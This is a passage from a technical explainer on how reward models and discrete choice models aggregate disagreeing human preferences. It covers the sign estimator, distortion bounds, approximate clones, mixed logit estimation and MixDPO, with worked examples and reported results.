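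where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread lets the model predict an uncertain choice even when the means are far apart. Another version gives each response a probability for each score on a fixed list.

They tested both on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of it, annotators had picked the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward models were not given these instructions, so the combined data contained disagreement that their inputs did not explain. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread around each response's mean. With the normal version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The other version had lower shares, which also dropped when the data were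 combined.

The team also tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of prompts. The two distributional models did so for 31 and 32 per cent when the researchers compared mean scores, but for 20 and 13 per cent when they compared the first percentile of each distribution, which is close to the lowest score that anyone would give. Using the first percentile, both models were about 66 per cent accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

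Using the first percentile effectively gives a veto to the people who dislike a response most. This is sensible for harmful requests, but it wouldn't have helped the students. Suppose information about the grant is worth 10 to a fifth of them and −1 to the rest, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it has an average value of +1.2, but its first percentile is −1, so the chatbot would leave it out.

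### Seventy per cent who barely care

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use an even simpler example with two groups. Suppose that 70 per cent of people gain 1 from a response, 30 per cent lose 10, and the alternative is worth 0 to everybody. The average utility of the response is

$$0.7\times1-0.3\times10=-2.3,$$

so by this standard the alternative is much better. If each person chooses according to a logit model, the share of choices that the response wins is

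$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-10)=0.7\times0.731+0.3\times0.00005\approx0.512.$$

The fitted reward is the log-odds of this share, about +0.05, so training would favour the response that does more harm than good. It would still do so if the minority lost 1,000 instead of 10. Average utility would fall to −299.3, but the response would still win 51.2 per cent of choices, because the minority already chose the alternative almost every time.

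The example assumes that one person's 10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale. But a larger logit utility may only mean that a person's answers are less noisy, as with the engineers in the first section. Anyone who averages these utilities must either assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy or have other evidence of how bad the response is for each person.

### How much weight does each person get?

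Real responses differ in many features at once. Aouad and colleagues have a more general result for this case, in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, with that person's own list of weights $\beta$. Let $X$ be the list of differences in features between two responses, and suppose that $X$ is normally distributed with mean zero. The weights that the pooled logit recovers are then proportional to

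$$E\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=E_X\big[\sigma(X^{\top}\beta)\,\big(1-\sigma(X^{\top}\beta)\big)\big].$$

The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and close to 0 for a nearly certain choice. The pooled logit therefore gives less weight to people whose choices are nearly certain, who may be the ones who care most.

The best fit $\hat\beta$ satisfies $E[\sigma(X^{\top}\hat\beta)X] = E[\sigma(X^{\top}\beta)X]$, where the second expectation also averages over people. For normal $X$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Stein's lemma gives $E_X[\sigma(X^{\top}\beta)X] = \Sigma\,w(\beta)\beta$. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives the formula.

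Aouad and colleagues add that in the limit, the people who care most strongly are ignored. This is too strong, because a person's influence on the result is their weight times the length of their $\beta$, and the length grows as the weight shrinks. If the differences are standard normal and three people have a $\beta$ of length 1, 10 and 100, their weights are 0.207, 0.039 and 0.004, but their influence is 0.21, 0.39 and 0.40. The third person cares a hundred times as much as the first and has about twice the influence, and caring even more would make almost no difference.

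### One rule, two complaints

Critics of the AMCE complain that an intense minority can prevail over a majority, as in the example of the five voters. Critics of reward models complain that a lukewarm majority can prevail over people who care far more. The same rule produces both results, and a small change to the 70/30 example is enough to switch from one to the other.

| Population | People in favour | Choices in favour | Average utility |
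|---|---|---|---|
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 10 | 70% | 51% | −2.3 |
| 65% gain 1, 35% lose 10 | 65% | 48% | −2.85 |

When 70 per cent are in favour, the reward model's ranking matches the majority preference but not the ranking by average utility. At 65 per cent, the reverse is true.

Counting choices gives opponents of the response more weight than a vote does, but less than average utility does. In a vote, an opponent counts as much as a supporter, and in average utility an opponent counts ten times as much. In a count of choices, an opponent counts about 2.2 times as much, because each supporter picks the response 73 per cent of the time, 23 points above an even split, while each opponent almost never picks it, which is 50 points below. Political scientists usually compare the result with a majority vote and alignment researchers compare it with average utility, so they notice different errors.

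The limit on each person's influence can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a way to estimate average utility more accurately without knowing who made each choice. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss from the first section, which fits the model to how often each response wins. They replace it with a classification loss, which counts only the choices that went to the lower-scored response. They call the result the sign estimator because it uses only the sign of the difference between two scores.

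The method assumes that disagreement is symmetric. Each person's utility for a response is the average plus a deviation, $\bar u(x)+\varepsilon(x)$, and the deviations as a whole must have the same distribution as their mirror image, $-\varepsilon$. Roughly, for each person who likes a response 3 units more than average, someone else likes it 3 units less. The mixed logit with normally distributed coefficients, a common model of disagreement in economics, meets this condition.

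Suppose that the average person gets $t$ more utility from $x_1$ than from $x_2$. The share of choices that $x_1$ wins is

$$g(t)=E\big[\sigma\big(t+\varepsilon(x_1)-\varepsilon(x_2)\big)\big].$$

If $t=0$, symmetry means that every person who leans towards $x_1$ has a counterpart who leans equally towards $x_2$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, their probabilities of choosing $x_1$ average to one half, so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. Because $g$ is increasing, people choose $x_1$ more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher. Ranking responses by average utility then agrees with the majority of choices in every pair, and no ranking has a lower classification loss.

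The pooled logit can go wrong even under symmetry. In a counterexample from Aouad and colleagues, responses differ in two features. Half the population gives these features weights of 2 and −1, and the other half gives them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature shouldn't matter. But the first half has stronger preferences and so chooses more consistently, which reduces its influence on the pooled logit. When the feature differences are standard normal, the pooled logit makes the second feature about 23 per cent as important as the first.

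The new loss changes in jumps, so ordinary training methods can't minimise it directly. Aouad and colleagues instead use a smooth approximation that gets steeper during training. The estimator's error also shrinks slowly, roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for an estimator whose error shrinks with the square root.

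The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, the model estimated how likely that person was to prefer each one. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth. They then generated choices from these functions and trained both kinds of reward model on those choices. The ordinary model disagreed with the true average about which response was better in 12 per cent of pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 63° for the ordinary model and 41° for the sign estimator, where 0° would be perfect and 90° would mean no relation.

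The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violations of it. When the researchers magnified the disagreements twelvefold, the error rates rose to 18 and 11 per cent. Hung and colleagues found that language models are poor at reproducing how real groups of people differ, so the disagreements in this test may have been milder or more regular than real ones.

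### When opinion is skewed

The sign estimator doesn't solve the 70/30 problem. Utilities there are far from symmetric around the average of −2.3, with 70 per cent of people 3.3 above it and 30 per cent 7.7 below it. The response wins 51.2 per cent of choices, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the pooled logit does. With only two responses, the two methods always agree, because each favours whichever response wins more than half of the choices.

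With three or more responses, switching to the sign estimator can produce a worse ranking. For the ten people and their three assistants, the sign estimator ranks the assistant that always asks first, because it beats each of the others six to four. The pooled logit ranks the one that sometimes asks first. If the four care much more than the six, the pooled logit's top choice has the higher average utility.

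Opinion is likely to be skewed when a response is slightly convenient for most people and very harmful to a few, as in the Pell Grant example. A developer who has reason to expect such cases shouldn't rely on the symmetry assumption.

### What no method can recover

A better loss function can't fix this in general, because pooled choices don't contain the necessary information. The 51.2 per cent in the example could also come from a population in which everyone gains 0.05 from the response, which would make the average utility +0.05 instead of −2.3. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons, any method's estimate of average utility can be arbitrarily far from the truth. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always get even the order of the responses right.

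Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly this ignorance can be. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that someone picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $k$ means more consistent choices. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

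$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For $k=5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case any method can miss about 60 per cent of the utility that was available.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With $k=5$, suppose that 20 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80 per cent get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks the special response and the majority picks it 38 per cent of the time, so overall it is chosen half the time. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them. Identifying it would require information about which choices came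 from the same person.

A pooled reward model has a worse guarantee. Its distortion is between $D(k)$ and $D(k)^2$, or between 2.5 and 6.4 for $k=5$, even if the developer doesn't limit how far the language model can move from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves $D(k)$ exactly. Without assigning scores, it searches for a mix of responses that wins at least half of the choices against any other permitted mix, including the one with the highest average utility. They prove that any such mix has at least $1/D(k)$ of the best possible average utility.

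These are worst cases, and results for typical populations may be much better. But the lower limit applies to every method that uses only one anonymous choice per person, so a developer who wants to do better needs other data.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to choose. It uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it is strong enough to favour one option, which takes less time when the options differ more in utility. Under this model, a weighted average of response times gives an unbiased estimate of average utility, even when the annotators are anonymous. But as in the five-value study, people who choose slowly are not necessarily indifferent, and they also need more time to read the AI's responses when those are long.

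### Which responses did people compare?

The limits described so far would remain even if annotators compared every pair equally often. In practice they compare some pairs much more often than others, which also changes the scores, just as the profile distribution changes an AMCE.

Gölz and colleagues construct an extreme case with three responses. Most comparisons involve response C, which most people love but the original language model almost never writes. Most people like A a little, and a tiny minority loves B. Nearly everyone picks C over A and over B, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because the minority picks it. Since people rarely compare A with B directly, the reward model scores B above A. The penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps C rare, so training effectively chooses between A and B, and it chooses B even though most people prefer A. The resulting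 loss in average utility can grow exponentially with $k$.

Scores that depend on lopsided comparisons are also fragile (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024, *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*). Suppose that in another dataset A and B each beat C 98 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model then predicts an even split between A and B. If A's share against C rises to 99.9 per cent, the model predicts that A beats B 95 per cent of the time. A small error in training can therefore greatly change the prediction for a pair that nobody compared.

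Near-duplicates cause a more ordinary problem. Procaccia and colleagues call them approximate clones and prove that adding one can substantially change a standard reward model's scores. Suppose that annotators see the always-asking assistant in four slightly different wordings, along with one version of each other assistant. The sometimes-asking assistant now wins 52 per cent of its contests on average and each version of the always-asking one wins 54 per cent, which reverses their order although nobody's preferences have changed.

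Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average score until the researchers added clones, after which those that focused on art did. The researchers suggest weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Clones then share one response's weight, and in the Paris experiment the scores stayed roughly the same after the clones were added.

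This weighting still ranks responses by a kind of Borda score, which weights rivals by how unusual they are. It also requires someone to define the space of all possible responses and a measure of distance within it. Weighting every region of that space equally is like using the uniform distribution in a conjoint survey, and a developer has as much reason to justify that choice as a survey researcher does. Procaccia and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't show how common clones are in real data.

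Leaderboards have the same weakness. Gölz and colleagues discuss Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between anonymous answers. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so a model's position can depend partly on which models it was compared with.

### Features that come together

Even a perfectly balanced set of pairs would not remove aliasing, because the features of a text tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how this affects a reward model. They took responses already rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated choices from a known rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training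 data.

| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar data would hardly notice the problem. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63. A language model trained against the scores may well produce responses in which the usual correlation no longer holds, which is where the reward model is least reliable.

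Letting annotators write their own prompts creates another difficulty. Doctors ask more technical questions than other people and may also like more technical answers. Other people rarely see those answers, so the data can't show how they would judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with the helpfulness and harmlessness data, using artificial labels for the missing combinations. When each group of annotators had judged only its own kind of prompt, the reward models predicted that group's views on the other kind correctly less than 55 per cent of the time, even though they received each annotator's objective as an input. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts, and improved further with a model design that discouraged the use of prompt type.

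Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also adapt the AMCE to text. Suppose that $Z^k$ is 1 if a response has some feature, such as a formal tone, and 0 if it doesn't, and that $z$ describes all its other features. A prime marks the rival response, and $L$ is 1 if the annotator picks the first response. They define

$$\text{AMCE}_k=\int E\big[L(Z^k=1,\;Z'^k=0,\;Z^{-k}=Z'^{-k}=z)\big]\,m(z)\,dz.$$

This is the chance that a response with the feature beats an otherwise identical one without it, averaged over the other features with weights $m(z)$ that the analyst chooses.

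Despite its name, this quantity differs from the one Hainmueller and colleagues defined. It involves no subtraction, so a feature that makes no difference has a value of one half instead of zero. It also compares options that are the same in every other respect, whereas the options in a conjoint survey can differ in every feature. The text version is therefore closer to the all-else-equal comparisons that Abramson and colleagues favour. If people always chose according to their preferences, it would equal the share who prefer the feature, averaged over the contexts in $m(z)$. With noisy choices, people with stronger preferences again count for more, up to the usual limit.

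It is difficult to estimate from existing data how a single feature of a response affects people's choices. The analyst must list every feature that affects those choices and measure each one reliably, and the data must contain all combinations of the features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting different data instead, by controlling the features of the responses and asking annotators to explain their choices. For example, a developer could rewrite a response in a formal tone without changing anything else and show both versions to randomly chosen annotators. That would be a conjoint experiment with real text in place of a table of attributes.

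## How does a mixed logit model describe disagreement?

A pooled reward model cannot represent disagreement because it gives all annotators the same utilities. If the data show who made each choice, an analyst can let utilities differ between people. Ten or twenty choices per person are rarely enough to estimate each person's coefficients separately, so a mixed logit estimates how the coefficients vary across the population. Economists first used mixed logits around 1980, to study demand for cars, but *Mixed Logit* (Train, 2003) explains that the models became fully usable only once computers could simulate the choice probabilities. They are now common in health research, where *Computational Strategies for Mixed Logit Estimation* (Zhao, Zhang and Gu, 2026) cites a review of 1,279 choice experiments, of which 573 used a mixed logit.

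### From one set of coefficients to a distribution

In the assistant survey, let person $n$ have their own list of coefficients, $\beta_n$, with one entry per feature. Let $x_{nt}$ be the features of the assistant they chose in task $t$ minus the features of the one they rejected. The ordinary logit probability of that choice is $\sigma(\beta_n^{\top}x_{nt})$. The analyst doesn't know $\beta_n$, but assumes that it comes from a population distribution with density $f(\beta\mid\theta)$, where $\theta$ might contain the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. The probability of the person's whole series of $T$ choices is then

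$$P_n(\theta)=\int\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma\big(\beta^{\top}x_{nt}\big)\Big]\,f(\beta\mid\theta)\,d\beta.$$

The product is the probability that a person with coefficients $\beta$ would make these choices. The density weights each $\beta$ by how common it is, and the integral averages over all of them. If everyone has the same $\beta$, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit.

Suppose that the coefficient on asking first has a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The share of people who favour asking is the share with a positive coefficient:

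$$P(\beta>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1}\right)\approx 0.69.$$

So 69 per cent of people want the assistant to ask and 31 per cent would rather it didn't. About 7 per cent have a coefficient above 2, which means they pick the assistant that asks at least 88 per cent of the time when the two assistants are otherwise alike.

Pooling the choices would hide this disagreement. The asking assistant wins 60 per cent of them overall, so an ordinary logit would give a coefficient of 0.41, as if everyone mildly liked being asked. The disagreement shows up when the same person chooses repeatedly. If everyone had the same 60 per cent chance of picking the asking assistant, 36 per cent of people would pick it twice in a row. In the mixed logit 40 per cent do, because someone who has picked it once probably likes it. The model can use this evidence only if the product of each person's choice probabilities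 is inside the integral.

*Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2012) estimates how much anglers like having a campground at their fishing site. The coefficient had a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, which implies that 53 per cent liked campgrounds and 47 per cent disliked them. The mean is close to zero because these likes and dislikes nearly cancel out, so it hides how strongly many anglers felt. Between two otherwise identical sites, an angler one standard deviation above the mean would pick the one with a campground 85 per cent of the time, and an angler one standard deviation below it would do so 18 per cent of the time.

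### Estimation by simulation

The integral usually has no exact formula, so software approximates it:

1. Pick provisional values for $\theta$, such as a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. For each person, draw many values of $\beta$ from the distribution with those parameters.
3. For each draw, calculate the probability of all the choices that the person actually made.
4. Average these probabilities over the draws.
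5. Add up the logarithms of the averages over all the people, then adjust $\theta$ and repeat until the total stops rising.

Take someone who saw four pairs that differed only in asking and picked the asking assistant every time. Three draws would give the following.

| Coefficient drawn | Chance of picking the asking assistant once | Chance of picking it all four times |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 2% |
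| 0.5 | 62% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 45% |

The last column averages 21 per cent, and the exact answer is 22 per cent. Real studies have many coefficients and use hundreds or thousands of draws, so the computation used to be slow. Zhao and colleagues cut the time for one simulated dataset from about 62 minutes to 3.2 seconds by using a better way to compute derivatives, a graphics processor and lower numerical precision.

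### Inferring one person's coefficients

Once the analyst has estimated the population distribution, Bayes' rule gives a distribution for each individual:

$$h(\beta\mid y_n,\theta)=\frac{P(y_n\mid\beta)\,f(\beta\mid\theta)}{P_n(\theta)},$$

where $y_n$ is the person's series of choices and $P(y_n\mid\beta)$ is the product from the first formula. Coefficients that make the person's choices likely gain weight and the others lose it. For the person who picked the asking assistant four times, the expected coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.40, and the chance that they dislike being asked falls from 31 to about 3 per cent.

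Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, studied 361 households that had each completed 8 to 12 tasks, choosing among four electricity suppliers in each task. They left out each household's last choice and then predicted it. The population distribution alone gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 35 per cent. Using the household's own earlier choices raised this to 50 per cent. The prediction improved for 260 households. It got worse for the other 101, perhaps partly because the last task involved trade-offs that the earlier ones had not.

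The model pulls these individual estimates towards the population average. Someone who rejected the asking assistant all four times gets an expected coefficient of −0.81. A person whose true coefficient is −3 has an 82 per cent chance of doing the same, so the model makes most people with this strong dislike look only mildly averse. Liu and Zhang argue that this pull distorts the estimates for unusual people. In their data on yogurt purchases, a pretrained AI model for tabular data predicted new choices better than a Bayesian model that shrinks estimates in this way, especially for consumers with 10 to 40 purchases. But the pretrained model doesn't estimate anybody's utilities, and they still recommend traditional choice models for interpretation.

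### What the approximation theorem guarantees

*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) proves a theorem that people often cite to justify using a mixed logit. The theorem is about models in which people choose the option with the highest utility and part of that utility is random. Under mild conditions (for instance, utility must be continuous and ties must have zero probability), some mixed logit matches the choice probabilities of any such model as closely as one likes.

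McFadden and Train's theorem guarantees that a good mixed logit exists, but the one an analyst has fitted may still be poor. The proof lets the analyst use any distribution of coefficients and replace the original attributes with complicated functions of them. McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show which distribution to use or how many terms to include, and that the data may not be enough to determine the parameters.

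In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) say that practitioners widely believe the theorem covers models with normally distributed coefficients, but that this is "certainly not true". In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) add that the theorem doesn't hold if the analyst forces the coefficients to be uncorrelated.

The list of attributes can also be too short. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed set of options, the number of attributes must generally be at least one less than the number of options for a model to approximate every possible mixture of rankings. In an application to four DVDs with two attributes, the usual mixed logit could not approximate half of all possible rankings.

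The assistant survey fails this test too. Its three yes-or-no features make eight possible assistants, so the model needs seven characteristics but has only three. Suppose some people want an explanation only from an assistant that acted without asking. In a weighted sum, the coefficient on explanations adds the same amount whether or not the assistant asked, so no distribution of coefficients can describe these people. Adding all the interactions (three between two features and one between all three) brings the total to the required seven. Many of the open-ended wishes about AI in the second section were conditional like this.

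### What each distribution assumes

The analyst's choice of distribution can determine whether people appear to disagree at all. A normal distribution always gives some people a positive coefficient and others a negative one, whereas a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the coefficient is normal, gives everyone the same sign. The two distributions below have the same mean and standard deviation.

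| Coefficient on asking first | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| People against asking | 31% | 0% |
| Median coefficient | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| People with a coefficient above 3 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the normal distribution, nearly a third of people would object to an assistant that always asks. With the lognormal, nobody would object, half of the population would barely care and a small group would care a great deal. The lognormal makes sense for an attribute like price, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same product. It is a bad choice for a contested value because it rules out in advance the opposition that the study is supposed to find.

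Analysts can compare how well different distributions fit. Revelt and Train tried four combinations on the electricity data. The best-fitting model used lognormal distributions for the coefficients on two pricing plans that they thought every customer must dislike, and the worst used normal distributions for all the non-price coefficients. The choice of distributions hardly affected some results. In all four models, the average household disliked long contracts and about 30 per cent preferred them.

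The models disagree more about people with extreme preferences. With normal coefficients, 2.5 per cent of households would pay at least 6 cents more per kilowatt-hour to stay with their local utility rather than switch to an unknown supplier. With uniform coefficients, which have a strict upper limit, none would. For an electricity company this is a detail. For an AI developer who wants to know whether a few users would suffer badly from a default setting, these few per cent are the main result, and they depend heavily on an assumption about the shape of the curve. All four of these distributions also lack a second peak, so none can describe a population that splits into two opposed camps with few people in between. (The next section discusses models that can.)

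Correlations between coefficients affect how many people favour a combination of features. Suppose that the coefficients on asking first and on explaining are both normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. If they are uncorrelated, 76 per cent of people would favour an assistant that does both over one that does neither. With a correlation of 0.8, meaning that people who like one feature tend to like the other, 70 per cent would. With a correlation of −0.8, 94 per cent would, because almost everyone who dislikes one feature likes the other enough to outweigh that dislike.

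Correlations between coefficients are common. For example, Hess and Train mention that Alpine hikers who value warming huts also tend to prefer easier trails. But many analysts assume that all correlations are zero, partly because a model with ten coefficients has 45 of them to estimate. When Zhao and colleagues allowed correlations in a study of health preferences, some estimates of what people would pay changed, and estimation took only about 30 seconds. Faster computation doesn't add data, however, and the estimated variances and correlations in their largest simulated models still had substantial errors.

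### Strong taste or consistent answers?

Even with the right distribution, a large coefficient may reflect either strong tastes or consistent answers, as with the engineers in the first section. Write person $n$'s coefficients as

$$\beta_n=s_n\,\alpha_n,$$

where $\alpha_n$ contains their tastes and $s_n$ is a positive number, the scale, which is large for people whose choices depend little on anything outside the model. If $s_n$ varies, all of a person's coefficients grow or shrink together.

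Fiebig and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how much of the variation in coefficients comes from differences in scale. Their generalised model multiplies the average tastes by a scale that varies from person to person and adds normally distributed differences in taste. They compared it with a normal mixed logit and with a model in which only the scale varies, using ten choice experiments on subjects from medical tests to pizza delivery. By two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, a model with varying scale fit best in all ten, the generalised model in seven and the scale-only model in three. The generalised model was better than the normal mixed logit at describing people who decide almost entirely by one attribute and people who seem to choose nearly at random.

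The better fit doesn't prove that people differ in consistency. Hess and Rose pointed out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012) that choices depend only on the product $s_n\alpha_n$. Multiplying a lognormal scale by normal tastes gives the coefficients a more flexible distribution, which may fit better whether or not anybody's scale varies. Fiebig and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, which describes the two kinds of model as just different ways of specifying how coefficients vary.

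Hess and Train explain why the estimated scale parameter is easy to misinterpret. If people who respond to rebates on efficient appliances also respond to cheap loans, a model that allows only scale to link the rebate and loan coefficients will attribute the whole correlation to scale, even if everyone is equally consistent in their choices.

Some researchers let the scale depend on a measured characteristic of the respondent or the task, as Swait and Louviere did in 1993. Hess and Rose don't object to this, but warn that the scale can then also pick up differences in taste that the model leaves out. They think a separate set of questions that also depends on the scale could help distinguish differences in scale from differences in taste.

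Differences in how consistently people answer distort some conclusions about values but not others. Since $s_n$ is positive, it can't turn a liking into a dislike, so the share of people who favour a feature doesn't depend on their consistency, but the estimated average utility does. Suppose half the population has an estimated coefficient of 2 on asking first and the other half has −1. The mean is 0.5, which appears to favour asking. But if the second half answers with twice as much noise, their coefficient on the first half's scale is −2, and the true average is zero.

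Ratios of one person's coefficients also remain meaningful, because the scale cancels. If the survey includes a price, an analyst can divide a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to estimate what each person would pay for that feature, although a dollar means more to some people than to others. Revelt and Train simplified this step by giving everyone the same price coefficient. This amounts to assuming that all households are equally consistent, by Hess and Rose's argument. A respondent who is more consistent than others might then appear willing to pay more for every feature.

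### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply the mixed logit to the training of language models. (This is Saki Imai, not the Imai who worked on conjoint experiments.) They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), described in the first section. Let $\Delta r$ be how much more the new model has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the original model. DPO minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(b\,\Delta r)$, where $b$ is a fixed positive number, here 0.1. MixDPO draws $b$ from a distribution $p(b)$ instead:

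$$\mathcal{L}=-E\Big[\log E_{b\sim p(b)}\,\sigma\big(b\,\Delta r\big)\Big].$$

The outer expectation is an average over comparisons. Training adjusts the language model and the parameters of $p(b)$ at the same time. In one version, $p(b)$ is lognormal and the software approximates the inner average with 16 draws per update. In the other, $p(b)$ is a gamma distribution, which also covers only positive numbers, and the inner average has an exact formula. The two versions took about 2 and 10 per cent longer to train than DPO.

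Imai and colleagues trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on about 55,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversial topics. Community Alignment covers several languages and cultures, but the team used only the English part. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data come from about 115 annotators, so the team expected less disagreement in them. On 425 test prompts per dataset, they used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training.

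| Win rate (%) | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The main result is that the gamma version gained 11.2 points with Pythia on PRISM, but on Anthropic's data the same version lost 11 points with Pythia and 17 with Llama. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO in these results, but most of its gains were small.

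The paper's appendix gives different figures for the same comparisons. There, the gain for Pythia on PRISM is 5.3 points (from 58.7 to 64.0), and the lognormal version scores 4 points below DPO for Pythia on Anthropic's data instead of 2 above. A lognormal distribution fixed in advance reached 63.5 per cent on PRISM, compared with 61.0 for the version that learned its distribution with the settings used in the main results. MixDPO may well help on PRISM, but these figures are too unstable to establish by how much, or whether the gain comes from learning the distribution.

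The team also measured how much more probable each model made the answers that annotators preferred. For Pythia on PRISM, this margin was at least as large as with DPO in every group by age, gender, education, employment and conversation type. Part of the increase may be automatic, because averaging over different values of $b$ flattens the curve, so the model needs a larger $\Delta r$ to predict a choice with the same confidence.

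MixDPO's main limitation is that its objective assumes everyone tends to prefer the same answer. Because $b$ is always positive, the sign of $\Delta r$ determines which answer that is, and annotators can differ only in how reliably they pick it. In the earlier 70/30 example, MixDPO would learn to favour the response that does more harm than good, just as DPO does. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

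MixDPO also draws a new $b$ for every comparison and doesn't link choices by the same person. The inner average therefore replaces $\sigma$ with another increasing curve, so the method is still a pooled model with a different assumption about noise. Imai and colleagues found that the variance of $b$ was generally higher for Community Alignment and PRISM than for Anthropic's data. They interpret this variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies, but it could equally reflect occasional careless answers from annotators who all have the same preferences.

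A closer equivalent of the mixed logit would give each annotator $n$ one set of weights for all their choices:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_n\log E_{b}\Big[\prod_t\sigma\big(b_1\Delta r_{1,nt}+b_2\Delta r_{2,nt}\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are separate scores, perhaps for caution and directness, and the weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ can be negative. With two or more weights, the model can describe annotators who agree about caution but disagree about directness, whereas a single weight that could change sign could only describe some people disliking everything that others like.

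## When does a latent class model describe disagreement better?

A latent class model describes disagreement better when a population divides into camps, a pattern that a mixed logit with normal coefficients can't describe. The latent class model assumes that people belong to a few classes and that everyone in a class has the same coefficients. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which class, but people's choices provide evidence.

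In the notation of the previous section, the probability of person $n$'s series of $T$ choices is

$$P_n=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma\big(\beta_c^{\top}x_{nt}\big),$$

where $\beta_c$ contains the coefficients of class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the share of people who belong to it. This is the mixed logit formula with a sum in place of the integral, so the software needs no random draws and the analyst doesn't have to choose a shape for the distribution. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, also let the shares depend on a person's characteristics $z_n$, such as age or country:

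$$\pi_{nc}=\frac{\exp(\theta_c^{\top}z_n)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(\theta_k^{\top}z_n)}.$$

### Fitting the classes

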